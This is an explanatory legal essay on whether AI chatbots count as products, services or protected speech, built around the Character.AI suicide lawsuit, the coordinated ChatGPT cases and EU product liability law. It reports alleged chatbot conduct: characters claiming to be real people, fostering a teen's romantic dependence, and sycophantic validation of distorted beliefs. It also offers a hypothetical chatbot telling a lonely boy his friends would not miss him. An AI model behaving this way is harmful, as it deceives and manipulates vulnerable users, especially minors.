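# How classifying an AI system as a tool, creative work, character or agent changes its regulation

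## Legal categories and the four descriptions of AI

The law has no single category for artificial intelligence. Legislatures have begun to write rules for AI systems, but many disputes about chatbots, image generators and software agents still fall under older bodies of law, including those on defective goods, free speech, copyright, defamation and agency (the law about people who act on behalf of others). Which of these applies depends partly on what kind of thing a court considers the AI system to be. Companies, regulators and plaintiffs therefore argue over how to describe these systems, and four descriptions recur: tool, creative work, character and agent.

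A Florida lawsuit shows how differently one product can be described. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. He had spent months talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, where each chatbot plays a "Character", such as a figure from *Game of Thrones*. The company's lawyers argued, as Bomboy reported in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (2025), that the chatbots' messages were "pure speech", which has the strongest protection under the First Amendment, the US constitutional rule that limits government restrictions on speech, including liability that courts impose. Garcia's lawyers replied that a machine has no intention to express anything. One of them, Meetali Jain, spoke of "a defective product" in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology.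 The company's argument could end the suit before anyone heard evidence, whereas under Garcia's the company might owe damages for a bad design even without proof that it had been careless.

### What a legal category does

A label is the word a party uses to describe an AI product, whether or not any law uses that word. A legal category is a class defined by statute or case law, such as "product" or "high-risk AI system", that determines which rules apply. Parties choose labels with categories in mind. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, describes an earlier dispute in which social media firms resisted the name "media companies" and preferred "technology companies" because the name could affect how regulators classified them.

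How something is classified can determine which law applies. In Florida, strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, covers only harm caused by a "product". If a company persuades the judge that it provides a service, the plaintiff must rely on other claims.

Classification can also settle who counts as the actor. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a case about an AI agent that had used someone else's computer system. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own once instructed. The judges held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the software, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick, who covered the ruling for Techdirt, thought the hard part was working out which person that was.

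A company's legal defences also depend on how courts classify its AI system. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company might keep some of that protection if judges compare its chatbot to a search engine. If they decide that it creates new content, the company may count as an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever is responsible for creating or developing content, and lose the protection.

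Legal personhood for AI is largely ruled out, at least for now. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) explains that Western legal systems divide the world into things and persons, and that AI remains a thing. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. In the Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway added a footnote to her order saying that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a hostile commentary on the order, called the footnote a strawman, since Garcia had sued companies and no one had claimed rights for the chatbot. His objection is reasonable and applies well beyond this case, because an argument about what an AI system is usually decides which human or company will be held responsible for it.

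### The four labels

A **tool** is an instrument that someone uses. Companies tend to call an AI system a tool when a customer has done something harmful with it, because the customer chose the task. But a plaintiff can accept that description and still sue the company that made and sold the tool, claiming it was faulty.

A **creative work** is something like a novel, a film or a video game. The label serves mainly as a defence. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes Character Technologies telling the court that judges had "consistently" dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The label also raises the copyright question of whose work it is.

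A **character** is a persona with a name, a manner and apparent feelings. Arguing that the character is invented is close to the creative-work defence, while arguing that users take it for a friend or therapist is closer to consumer-protection law and to recent state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship.

Calling a program an AI **agent** does not make it a legal agent, because the word has two meanings. Engineers use it for software that carries out tasks on its own. Lawyers use it for a person or firm that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and whose acts can bind the principal or make it liable.

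The pairings in the table are tendencies, and each needs testing against actual cases.

| Label | Law that tends to come with it | Party that tends to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Product liability; copyright rules on who is the author | The user for how they use it; the maker for defects |
| Creative work | First Amendment; copyright; defamation | The author or publisher, often with a strong defence |
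| Character | Consumer protection; companion-chatbot laws; free speech if it counts as fiction | The company that runs the character |
| Agent | Agency and contract law; computer-access law | The person or firm for whom it acts |

### The layers of one product

Part of the confusion comes from treating "the AI" as one thing, when a single product has several layers and a label may suit only one of them. The model, in this case a large language model, produces text. The instructions and persona tell the model whom to play. The app is the software around both, including sign-up, age checks, payments and buttons for reporting abuse. The outputs are what the system produces in response to a user. Some systems have a further layer, the actions they take through other software, such as sending an email or placing an order.

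Different parties can be responsible for each layer. In the Florida case, Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the model and helped build it into the app. Under Conway's order, a component supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the supplier plays a substantial part in integrating it and the integration makes the finished product defective. Conway let Garcia's claim go forward. Goldman worried that under this reasoning, anyone who supplies a model for other firms to build on could face strict liability for what those firms do with it.

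It is less clear who makes the persona. Users of Character.AI can write their own Characters by entering a name, a description and a definition, so the company can argue that someone else made them. Garcia alleged that even these custom Characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. How much the user and the company each contribute is a question of fact that no court answered.

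People also move a label from one layer of an AI system to another, sometimes without saying so. Conway treated Character.AI as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, not from the "ideas or expressions" within it. A day after she signed the order, Garcia's lawyers, in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the core issue as whether the language model was a defective product. The claim against Google did involve the model as a component, but a ruling about missing age checks is much narrower than one about language models.

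The Characters in that suit only produced messages. Once a system can also buy things or log in to accounts, a free-speech defence looks less natural, and it becomes more pressing to decide whose acts those are.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the harm. In Florida, a person owes this duty when their conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others and they are in a position to control the risk.

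Strict liability does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. If a rung snaps on a new ladder and the buyer falls, a buyer suing for negligence has to show that the manufacturer did something careless, such as skipping an inspection. In a strict liability suit, the buyer has to show only that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall. The textbook chapter *Product Liability* bases the rule on two assumptions, that some products endanger people however carefully they are made and that injured consumers should have some way to seek compensation. According to another textbook chapter, *Products Liability*, plaintiffs usually plead both theories along with a contract claim for breach of warranty.

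Classifying an AI system as a product also increases the number of possible defendants. According to LexisNexis' *Understanding the Interplay Between Strict Liability and Products Liability*, the manufacturer, the distributor and the retailer can all be liable. The United States has no federal product liability law, so the rules may differ by state.

Suppose the buyer instead falls after following bad advice in a book about ladders. Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so strict liability is probably unavailable, and a negligence claim may face a First Amendment defense. A chatbot shares features with both the ladder and the book.

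### How much a motion to dismiss decides

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a lawsuit early. The judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim, so denying the motion settles very little on the merits. Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. On free speech, she wrote only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. TLPC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged similar caution in a brief supporting Garcia, arguing that the speech question needed facts that no one had yet gathered.

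Such rulings can also stand for a long time without review, because a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE notes on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The next test would normally be summary judgment, when the judge looks at the evidence. Goldman expected that several points might look different by then. For instance, Google might show that someone had dealt with the safety concerns its employees had raised about the earlier model.

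The case never reached that stage. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026 and ended the case for good on October 15, according to Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court dockets on an app maker's website. By his count, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of late October 2026. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning, but a trial judge's order does not bind them. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the speech argument is already back in federal court, where a widow who blames ChatGPT for helping a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University is contesting it.

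### Analogy and definition

Much of the law in these disputes is common law, which judges build up case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes following precedent, when the earlier case is the same as the present one, from reasoning by analogy, when the earlier case is merely similar. Disputes over a new technology seldom have an earlier case that is the same, so lawyers argue over which similar case the judge should use.

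In Florida the company compared its Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1980s case in which a federal appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a cat trained by his owners to imitate human speech, because he was not a "person". The company's lawyers called the comparison "misplaced" because the cat case did not concern the rights of listeners. Conway cited the cat case and told the company that it had to explain how a chatbot is like a protected medium, not just point to a resemblance.

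The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar dispute in copyright. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the systems "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics of that account preferred to compare the systems to an art inspector who measures every picture and keeps only the measurements. The company has copied the pictures under the first description, but may have done nothing that copyright law restricts under the second. Judges have reason to rely on such comparisons because extending existing rules takes less work than reopening first principles, but a comparison that sounds apt can hide what is new about the technology.

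When a statute defines its own categories, a judge asks whether the facts meet the definition, and resemblance to a book or a ladder matters much less. US federal law, for example, defines AI as "a machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on where people use them, not on their architecture, so the name "agent" does not put a system into that class or keep it out. Everyday language still affects how statutes apply, because judges in many countries read statutory terms in their ordinary meaning. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises the concern that human-like words for AI can shape legal definitions and duties.

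### Advertisements, court filings and statutes

A label in an advertisement, a label in a court filing and a category in a statute are three different things. An advertising label is meant for customers, and a plaintiff may later use it as evidence of what the company led them to expect. But it can be unclear whether a word is advertising. Garcia's deceptive-practices claim cited Characters with names such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Conway let the claim proceed, though Garcia had not alleged that her son believed the therapist was licensed. Goldman thought the names looked more like gameplay than marketing for licensed services.

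A label in a court filing is an argument, and a judge need not accept a legal conclusion just because a party presents it as a fact. A company may also describe itself differently on different occasions. Character Technologies defended its chatbots' output as "pure speech" in 2025. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it called itself an AI "entertainment platform", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

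A statutory category applies to any company that meets its definition, whatever the company calls its product. But a legislature can make the company's own words part of the test. The EU AI Act does this with "intended purpose", the use that a provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so advertising copy can help decide which rules apply to a system.

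## Product or service: who pays when a chatbot's design causes harm

Both Character Technologies and OpenAI have told courts that they provide a service. If a judge agrees, the plaintiff cannot use strict liability and has to show what each defendant did wrong, as in a suit against an accountant or a hospital. The plaintiff also cannot rely on the rule that any seller in the chain of sale can be liable for a fault, even a shop that had no way of spotting it.

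### Aeronautical charts and a mushroom guide

US courts take much of their definition of a product from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sets out case law as rules. Many state courts have chosen to adopt these rules. Section 402A of the second Restatement (1965) made sellers strictly liable for defective products. Its drafters did not define "product" but gave examples, including a car, a water heater and a chair. The third Restatement (1998) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, also count if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

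Printed information fits this definition awkwardly, because the paper is tangible but the buyer pays for what is on it. The best-known cases concern Jeppesen, which publishes the charts pilots follow when landing by instruments. After an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding in *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) that the chart was defective, although all its figures were right. The chart showed the approach once from above and once from the side. The two drawings appeared to share a scale, but one covered 15 miles and the other three, so a pilot who glanced between them could misjudge how low to fly.

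Other Jeppesen charts contained errors of fact. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the Second Circuit applied strict liability to a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen lost despite arguing that it had only reproduced a faulty government procedure.

In *Winters v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit declined to treat a book's contents as a product. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought its copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. The plaintiffs relied on the Jeppesen cases, but the judges thought a chart was a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was a work of thought and expression, more like a book about how to use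 a compass. They feared that liability without fault would discourage people from publishing ideas, and they also held that Putnam had no duty to check the author's facts. In passing, they suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

Decades before anyone sued over a chatbot, the judges were already separating tools from creative, or at least expressive, works. The distinction was never very clear. The mushroom pickers used their guide much as a pilot uses a chart, to decide what to do next, and a factual error harmed them just as one had caused the West Virginia crash. The distinction seems to have depended on how much was left to the reader's judgment. A chatbot that tells someone whether the mushroom in a photograph is safe to eat would be harder to classify than either the chart or the book.

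### What Garcia alleged

For its May 2025 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to accept Garcia's allegations as true. She alleged that her son downloaded Character.AI, which was rated for ages 12 and up, in April 2023. One of the *Game of Thrones* Characters he talked to asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's romantic interest. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. He left the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the Character and took his own life.

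Garcia argued that the company had built the app to have this kind of hold on a child. The Characters stuttered, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", and showed an ellipsis as if someone were typing. Many insisted that they were real people when a user asked. The app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to report a problem or block indecent content.

### How the judge divided the claims

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company also argued that software is not a tangible good. Garcia's lawyers called this an "all or nothing" approach. They said the app might have some features of a service and still have many of a product.

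Judge Conway started from the Restatements, since Florida's highest court had adopted section 402A in 1976. That court looks at the rule's purpose and what other states have done when deciding whether to extend strict liability to something new. Other courts generally do not count words and ideas as products. They had rejected claims that a video game led a player to stab the plaintiff's son and that *Dungeons & Dragons* materials were dangerous in themselves. They had also distinguished a physical medium from its content, so a cassette can be a product while the film on it is not.

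On whether an app is a product, Conway relied mainly on a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft, the ride-hailing company. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea in it. Conway also cited a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, where the plaintiff objected to missing age checks and to an interface that listed the nearest users first. Neither authority is strong, because the Lyft ruling binds no other court and the parties in the Grindr case ended it before a district judge had adopted the recommendation. The Lyft judge also reasoned that the tangible medium that delivers the information is a product, but Conway did not explain how a downloaded app is tangible.

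She then divided Garcia's complaints into those about content and those about design. The first group covered the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. The second covered the missing age checks and reporting tools, the human mannerisms and the lack of a filter. Conway wrote that the conversations might have harmed Sewell, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She therefore treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions within it.

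This reasoning depends heavily on two steps. Conway treated the Characters' mannerisms as part of the design, although a stutter or a claim to be human reaches the user as words on a screen. And if a harmful message counts as a design problem whenever the design made it possible, almost every harmful message will count, because a chatbot cannot produce any message without its design.

Garcia's claim that the company should have warned users also survived. The company objected that she had not shown that she habitually read warnings. Conway knew of no rule requiring her to show this, and Garcia had said that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. Such a claim depends less on how the chatbot is classified, because the plaintiff is objecting to the lack of a warning.

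### How far the ruling reached

Classifying the app as a product brought Google further into the case. Conway would not treat Google as a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to a model that Google had described publicly. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without the specialised chips Google supplied through its cloud service. Conway found these allegations sufficient at this stage. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, for which Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew the app was defective. Strict liability does not require such proof. Apple, whose store also distributed the app, was not a defendant.

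Lawyers disagreed about how much Conway had decided. Morrison Foerster's title describes a new status for software in general. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* treats the app as a product only when the defect lies in its design, which is closest to the order's wording. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, told readers that the company's two founders "must also remain defendants", but Conway had rejected their objection to being sued in Florida only for the time being, and allowed them to raise it again in 90 days, after Garcia had gathered evidence. Eric Goldman's blog raised the possibility that early wins like this one give plaintiffs "false hope". That doubt is fair, because Conway had only the complaint in front of her.

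No higher court ever reviewed her reasoning. The settlement of January 2026, on terms the parties did not disclose, came before any appeal.

### Raine and the California cases

Adam Raine, who was 16, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI already had a way to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content. In its answer to the complaint that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, misuse of ChatGPT. This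 is the usual form of the tool argument, which focuses on how a person used the product.

More families sued, and on February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve cases under a California procedure that brings similar suits from different counties before one judge. The court record, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes his order and the memorandum in which seven plaintiffs requested coordination. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Murphy stayed all twelve cases, including any challenges to the complaints, until a coordinating judge was in place. A judge would normally first decide whether ChatGPT is a product when ruling on such a challenge.

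The plaintiffs had called the proceeding "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the court called it "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The court's title seems to imply that ChatGPT is a product, but it doesn't decide whether it is one, and OpenAI contests the point. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service".

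California law gives the company good reason to fight over that phrase. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's Supreme Court, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI may have to prove to a jury that the benefits of features such as its memory outweigh their risks.

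Earlier rulings differ on whether product liability law covers social media platforms. In 2023 a California state judge held that the platforms were not "products" under that law, but she let the users' negligence claims go ahead. The same year a federal judge in the state examined the platforms feature by feature and found some alleged defects similar enough to defects in tangible goods for product liability law to apply. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, warns that courts may resist the Raines' strict liability theory because they usually treat software as a service.

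Few developments since then concern the product question. In April 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge, declined to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, reasoning that the state cases would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He was deciding which court should hear the dispute. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints share long passages. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on December 1, 2026, the families still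 did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### Sorting one chatbot's faults

A made-up case helps show the difficulty with Conway's line. Suppose a 15-year-old signs up for a chatbot that does not ask his age. Over a winter he tells it about his loneliness. The chatbot stores what he says and brings it up on later nights, until it seems like the only one who knows him. One evening it writes that his friends would not miss him. He harms himself, and his parents sue over the missing age check, the memory feature and the message about his friends.

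The missing age check is easy to treat as a design defect, because the parents' lawyer can describe it without quoting any messages and the company could have fixed it without changing what the chatbot writes. The lawyer will need the messages later to prove causation, by showing that getting past the sign-up led to harm.

The chatbot's memory is mostly a matter of design, because the company decided what the system stores, how long it keeps it and whether a user can erase it. Garcia (2025) complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee about memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", and the California plaintiffs list persistent memory as a defect, along with round-the-clock availability and heightened sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. But a stored fact affects the boy only when the chatbot uses it in a reply, so the company would argue that he became attached through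 the conversation, which is content. A judge who followed Conway, who counted the mannerisms as design, would probably side with the parents.

The sentence about his friends is both content and a result of the chatbot's design. If it appeared in a novel, the publisher would cite *Winters* and very likely win. But the parents have an argument that the mushroom pickers did not. The passage in the mushroom guide had a writer, and the publisher could have corrected it without changing the rest of the book. No person wrote the chatbot's sentence. It resulted from the training data, the company's instructions to the model, the stored details about the boy and the lack of a filter that might have stopped it. Because the sentence did not exist until it appeared in the chat, the company could have prevented it only by changing the system.

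Neither extreme works well. If every harmful sentence is a design defect, a company faces strict liability for a chatbot's bad mushroom advice when a publisher would owe nothing for the same words in print. If no sentence can be evidence of a defect, the company escapes strict liability for the part of its system that most shapes users' experience. The California plaintiffs lean toward treating harmful sentences as defects. In their memorandum, they object that ChatGPT validates distorted beliefs and fails to challenge them, and they call all of this "design-based harms".

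A more workable approach may be to ask how often the system produces such a sentence. If engineers replayed the boy's conversation a thousand times and a sentence like that appeared once, it would be hard to call the system defective. If it appeared 300 times, and a filter the company already owned would have cut that to five, it would be good evidence of a bad design. This resembles the third Restatement's test for design defects, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The Raines' point about copyright blocking is the same type of argument, since they say the safer design already existed. The speech problem remains, because a filter that works on the meaning of messages also changes what adults may read.

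### Europe's answer and a proposal in Congress

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, defines products as movable things and expressly includes software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, mention AI systems and treat software as a product whether it is stored on a device or supplied as a cloud service. OpenAI's phrase "software-based service" would therefore be of little help to it in a European court.

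The directive suits chatbot claims in other ways. Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The injured person can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the company can rebut the presumption. Makers of defective components can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative may have to pay.

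However, EU law also distinguishes design from content. The directive's recital on AI systems says that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result in 2021 in *KRONE-Verlag*, where an Austrian newspaper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The directive does not say whether a chatbot's harmful advice is like the column or like a malfunction in the software that produced it, so European judges will have to decide.

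The directive has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring their national laws into line. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so in early December 2026 the 1985 directive still governed everything already on sale. The cut-off may matter less for a chatbot than it seems, because under the recitals a substantial modification, including one a company makes through a software update, can count as putting a new product on the market.

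In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A firm that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law, so each state still decides whether AI systems count as products. If Congress passed the Act, it would settle that question, but companies could still argue that the First Amendment, which a statute cannot override, protects their chatbots' output as speech.

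### Whether software makers should pay without fault

One argument against strict liability for software is that many people could sue and many causes may be involved. Goldman thought plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". A ladder's maker can test it for its one main use, but a general chatbot has no fixed use, and no one can test every conversation in advance. The harm also often depends on a person's own act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument, in the suit over the Florida State University shooting, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A further concern, from *Winters*, is that companies which must pay for every harmful sentence will make their systems say less to everyone.

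Supporters of strict liability can answer much of this from product law itself. In design cases the plaintiff usually has to prove more than an injury. The third Restatement requires a reasonable alternative design, and under California's second test courts weigh risks against benefits, so a company whose design was the safest sensible one should win under either. Product law also has rules for misuse that a maker could not have foreseen. And the old reason for strict liability applies rather well to a chatbot company. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can anticipate hazards and insure against them in a way that a customer cannot. Unlike a bottler, which loses sight of the bottle once it leaves the plant, a chatbot company can keep records of conversations, measure how often its system goes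 wrong and change it for every user overnight.

A company that convinces a court that its chatbot is not a product may still face a jury on a negligence claim, though with a better chance of winning. The California judge who refused to call social media platforms products still let negligence claims go forward, and Conway let Garcia's negligence claim proceed alongside her strict liability claim.

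The reply works less well for a firm further up the supply chain. The company that runs the chatbot can see the conversations and change the app. A firm that only licensed a model to it may be able to do neither, and would be paying for someone else's choices about age checks and memory. The component rule that Conway applied to Google offers such a firm some protection. But where a model supplies most of a chatbot's behaviour, a plaintiff can easily argue that the defect was in the component.

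## Creative work or machine output: free speech as a defence

A company that persuades a judge its chatbot is a service still has to answer a negligence claim, but persuading the judge that the lawsuit would punish protected speech may defeat the whole case. Character Technologies made this free speech argument against all of Megan Garcia's claims. OpenAI has since made it in a suit over a mass shooting, and Elon Musk's company xAI has made it to challenge a state law.

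### Why damages count as a restriction on speech

The First Amendment binds governments, and Garcia was a private person suing private companies, but it can still apply because courts are part of government. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case, the Supreme Court reasoned that a state court uses state power when it orders someone to pay for what they said. It extended this reasoning to claims for emotional distress in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), over a parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, and applied it again in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). The father in *Snyder* had won millions of dollars at trial from a church that picketed his son's military funeral, but he lost the award on First Amendment grounds.

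A defendant who relies on this rule argues that the material is speech and isn't one of the few kinds the First Amendment leaves unprotected, such as defamation, obscenity, true threats and incitement. Incitement is defined narrowly. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the speaker must intend to cause immediate lawless action, and the words must be likely to cause it. Clay Calvert, a free-speech scholar at the Washington think tank AEI, wrote in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that protecting chatbot output "would likely thwart most tort causes of action", meaning civil claims such as negligence, unless the plaintiff could prove incitement. Judges can often decide whether the First Amendment applies from the complaint alone, before the plaintiff has seen any internal documents.

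### A song, a role-playing game and violent video games

Character Technologies could cite older cases, including two in which families blamed Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game *Dungeons & Dragons* for suicides (Courthouse News, *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment*, 2025).

In the Osbourne case, *McCollum v. CBS*, the parents of a 19-year-old sued after he took his own life in 1984 while listening to Osbourne's records. A California appeals court ruled against them in 1988. The judges found no call to immediate action in the lyrics and thought that no rational person would mistake a song for a literal command. They also held that Osbourne and his record company could not have foreseen the death.

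The *Dungeons & Dragons* case gives the company less support. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a federal appeals court ruled for the game's publisher under ordinary Kentucky negligence law and did not decide the constitutional question. Character Technologies therefore somewhat overstated its case when it told Judge Conway that courts had "consistently" used the First Amendment to dismiss such claims.

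The best authority for this defence was *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do. California argued that games were different because the player takes part. Scalia replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding how the story went since 1969. *Brown* gave games the same protection as literature, though it concerned a statute and not a lawsuit by an injured person. Lower courts had already protected game makers in injury suits. In 2002 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a case against several game makers over the Columbine school shooting, partly on free-speech grounds.

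Media companies have lost some of these cases. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one forced another motorist off the road, killing him. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book.

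The judges in the Osbourne case declined to apply *Weirum* because a record involves no "dynamic interaction" with a particular listener. *Weirum* matters for chatbots because their conversations consist almost entirely of such interaction. Character Technologies could cite *Brown* on interactivity, but a player shooting at a monster is not interacting in quite the same way as a lonely boy who gets a reply to what he has just confessed.

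### Game characters and the right to listen

According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared talking to a Character with talking to computer-controlled figures in a game and to other people on social media.

The company then argued that the judge did not need to decide who was speaking. Its motion, quoted in O'Shea's *Artificial Intelligence, Free Speech, and Corporate Constitutional Rights*, relied on the public's "right to receive information and ideas". This right is well established. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The foreign publishers may have had no First Amendment rights, but the American addressees did. The company also cited Scalia's line, quoted by Bomboy,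 that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech, not speakers".

The company therefore concluded that a judgment for Garcia would restrict what millions of other people could read. It said she was plainly suing over words, because her complaint reproduced dozens of messages. She had also asked for changes to the app that would stop Characters from appearing to be real people or telling personal anecdotes.

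Eric Goldman's blog suggests why the company might prefer not to name a speaker. Calling the chatbots' words its own would have made it harder to deny being their publisher in a defamation case. Goldman thought the choice gave up some of the company's strongest arguments, and he disliked praising a listener's rights when the listener was a boy allegedly addicted to what he was hearing. O'Shea, who campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, objected more bluntly that the companies were defending themselves with the rights of the child whose death had led to the lawsuit. Legally, though, the company was relying on the rights of all its users, few of whom had been harmed.

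### Garcia's reply

Garcia's lawyers answered that expression requires someone who means to express something. They cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, in which the Supreme Court asked whether the protester had intended to convey a message. They said a language model has no such intentions. The company replied that its Characters produced "pure speech", which requires no inquiry into intent.

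The existing cases favoured the company's argument. The Court developed the test in *Johnson* to decide when an action, such as burning a flag, counts as speech, and it does not usually ask what a writer meant before protecting a sentence. But in every case either side could cite, the words came directly or indirectly from a human, and the dispute was about whether protection depends on that.

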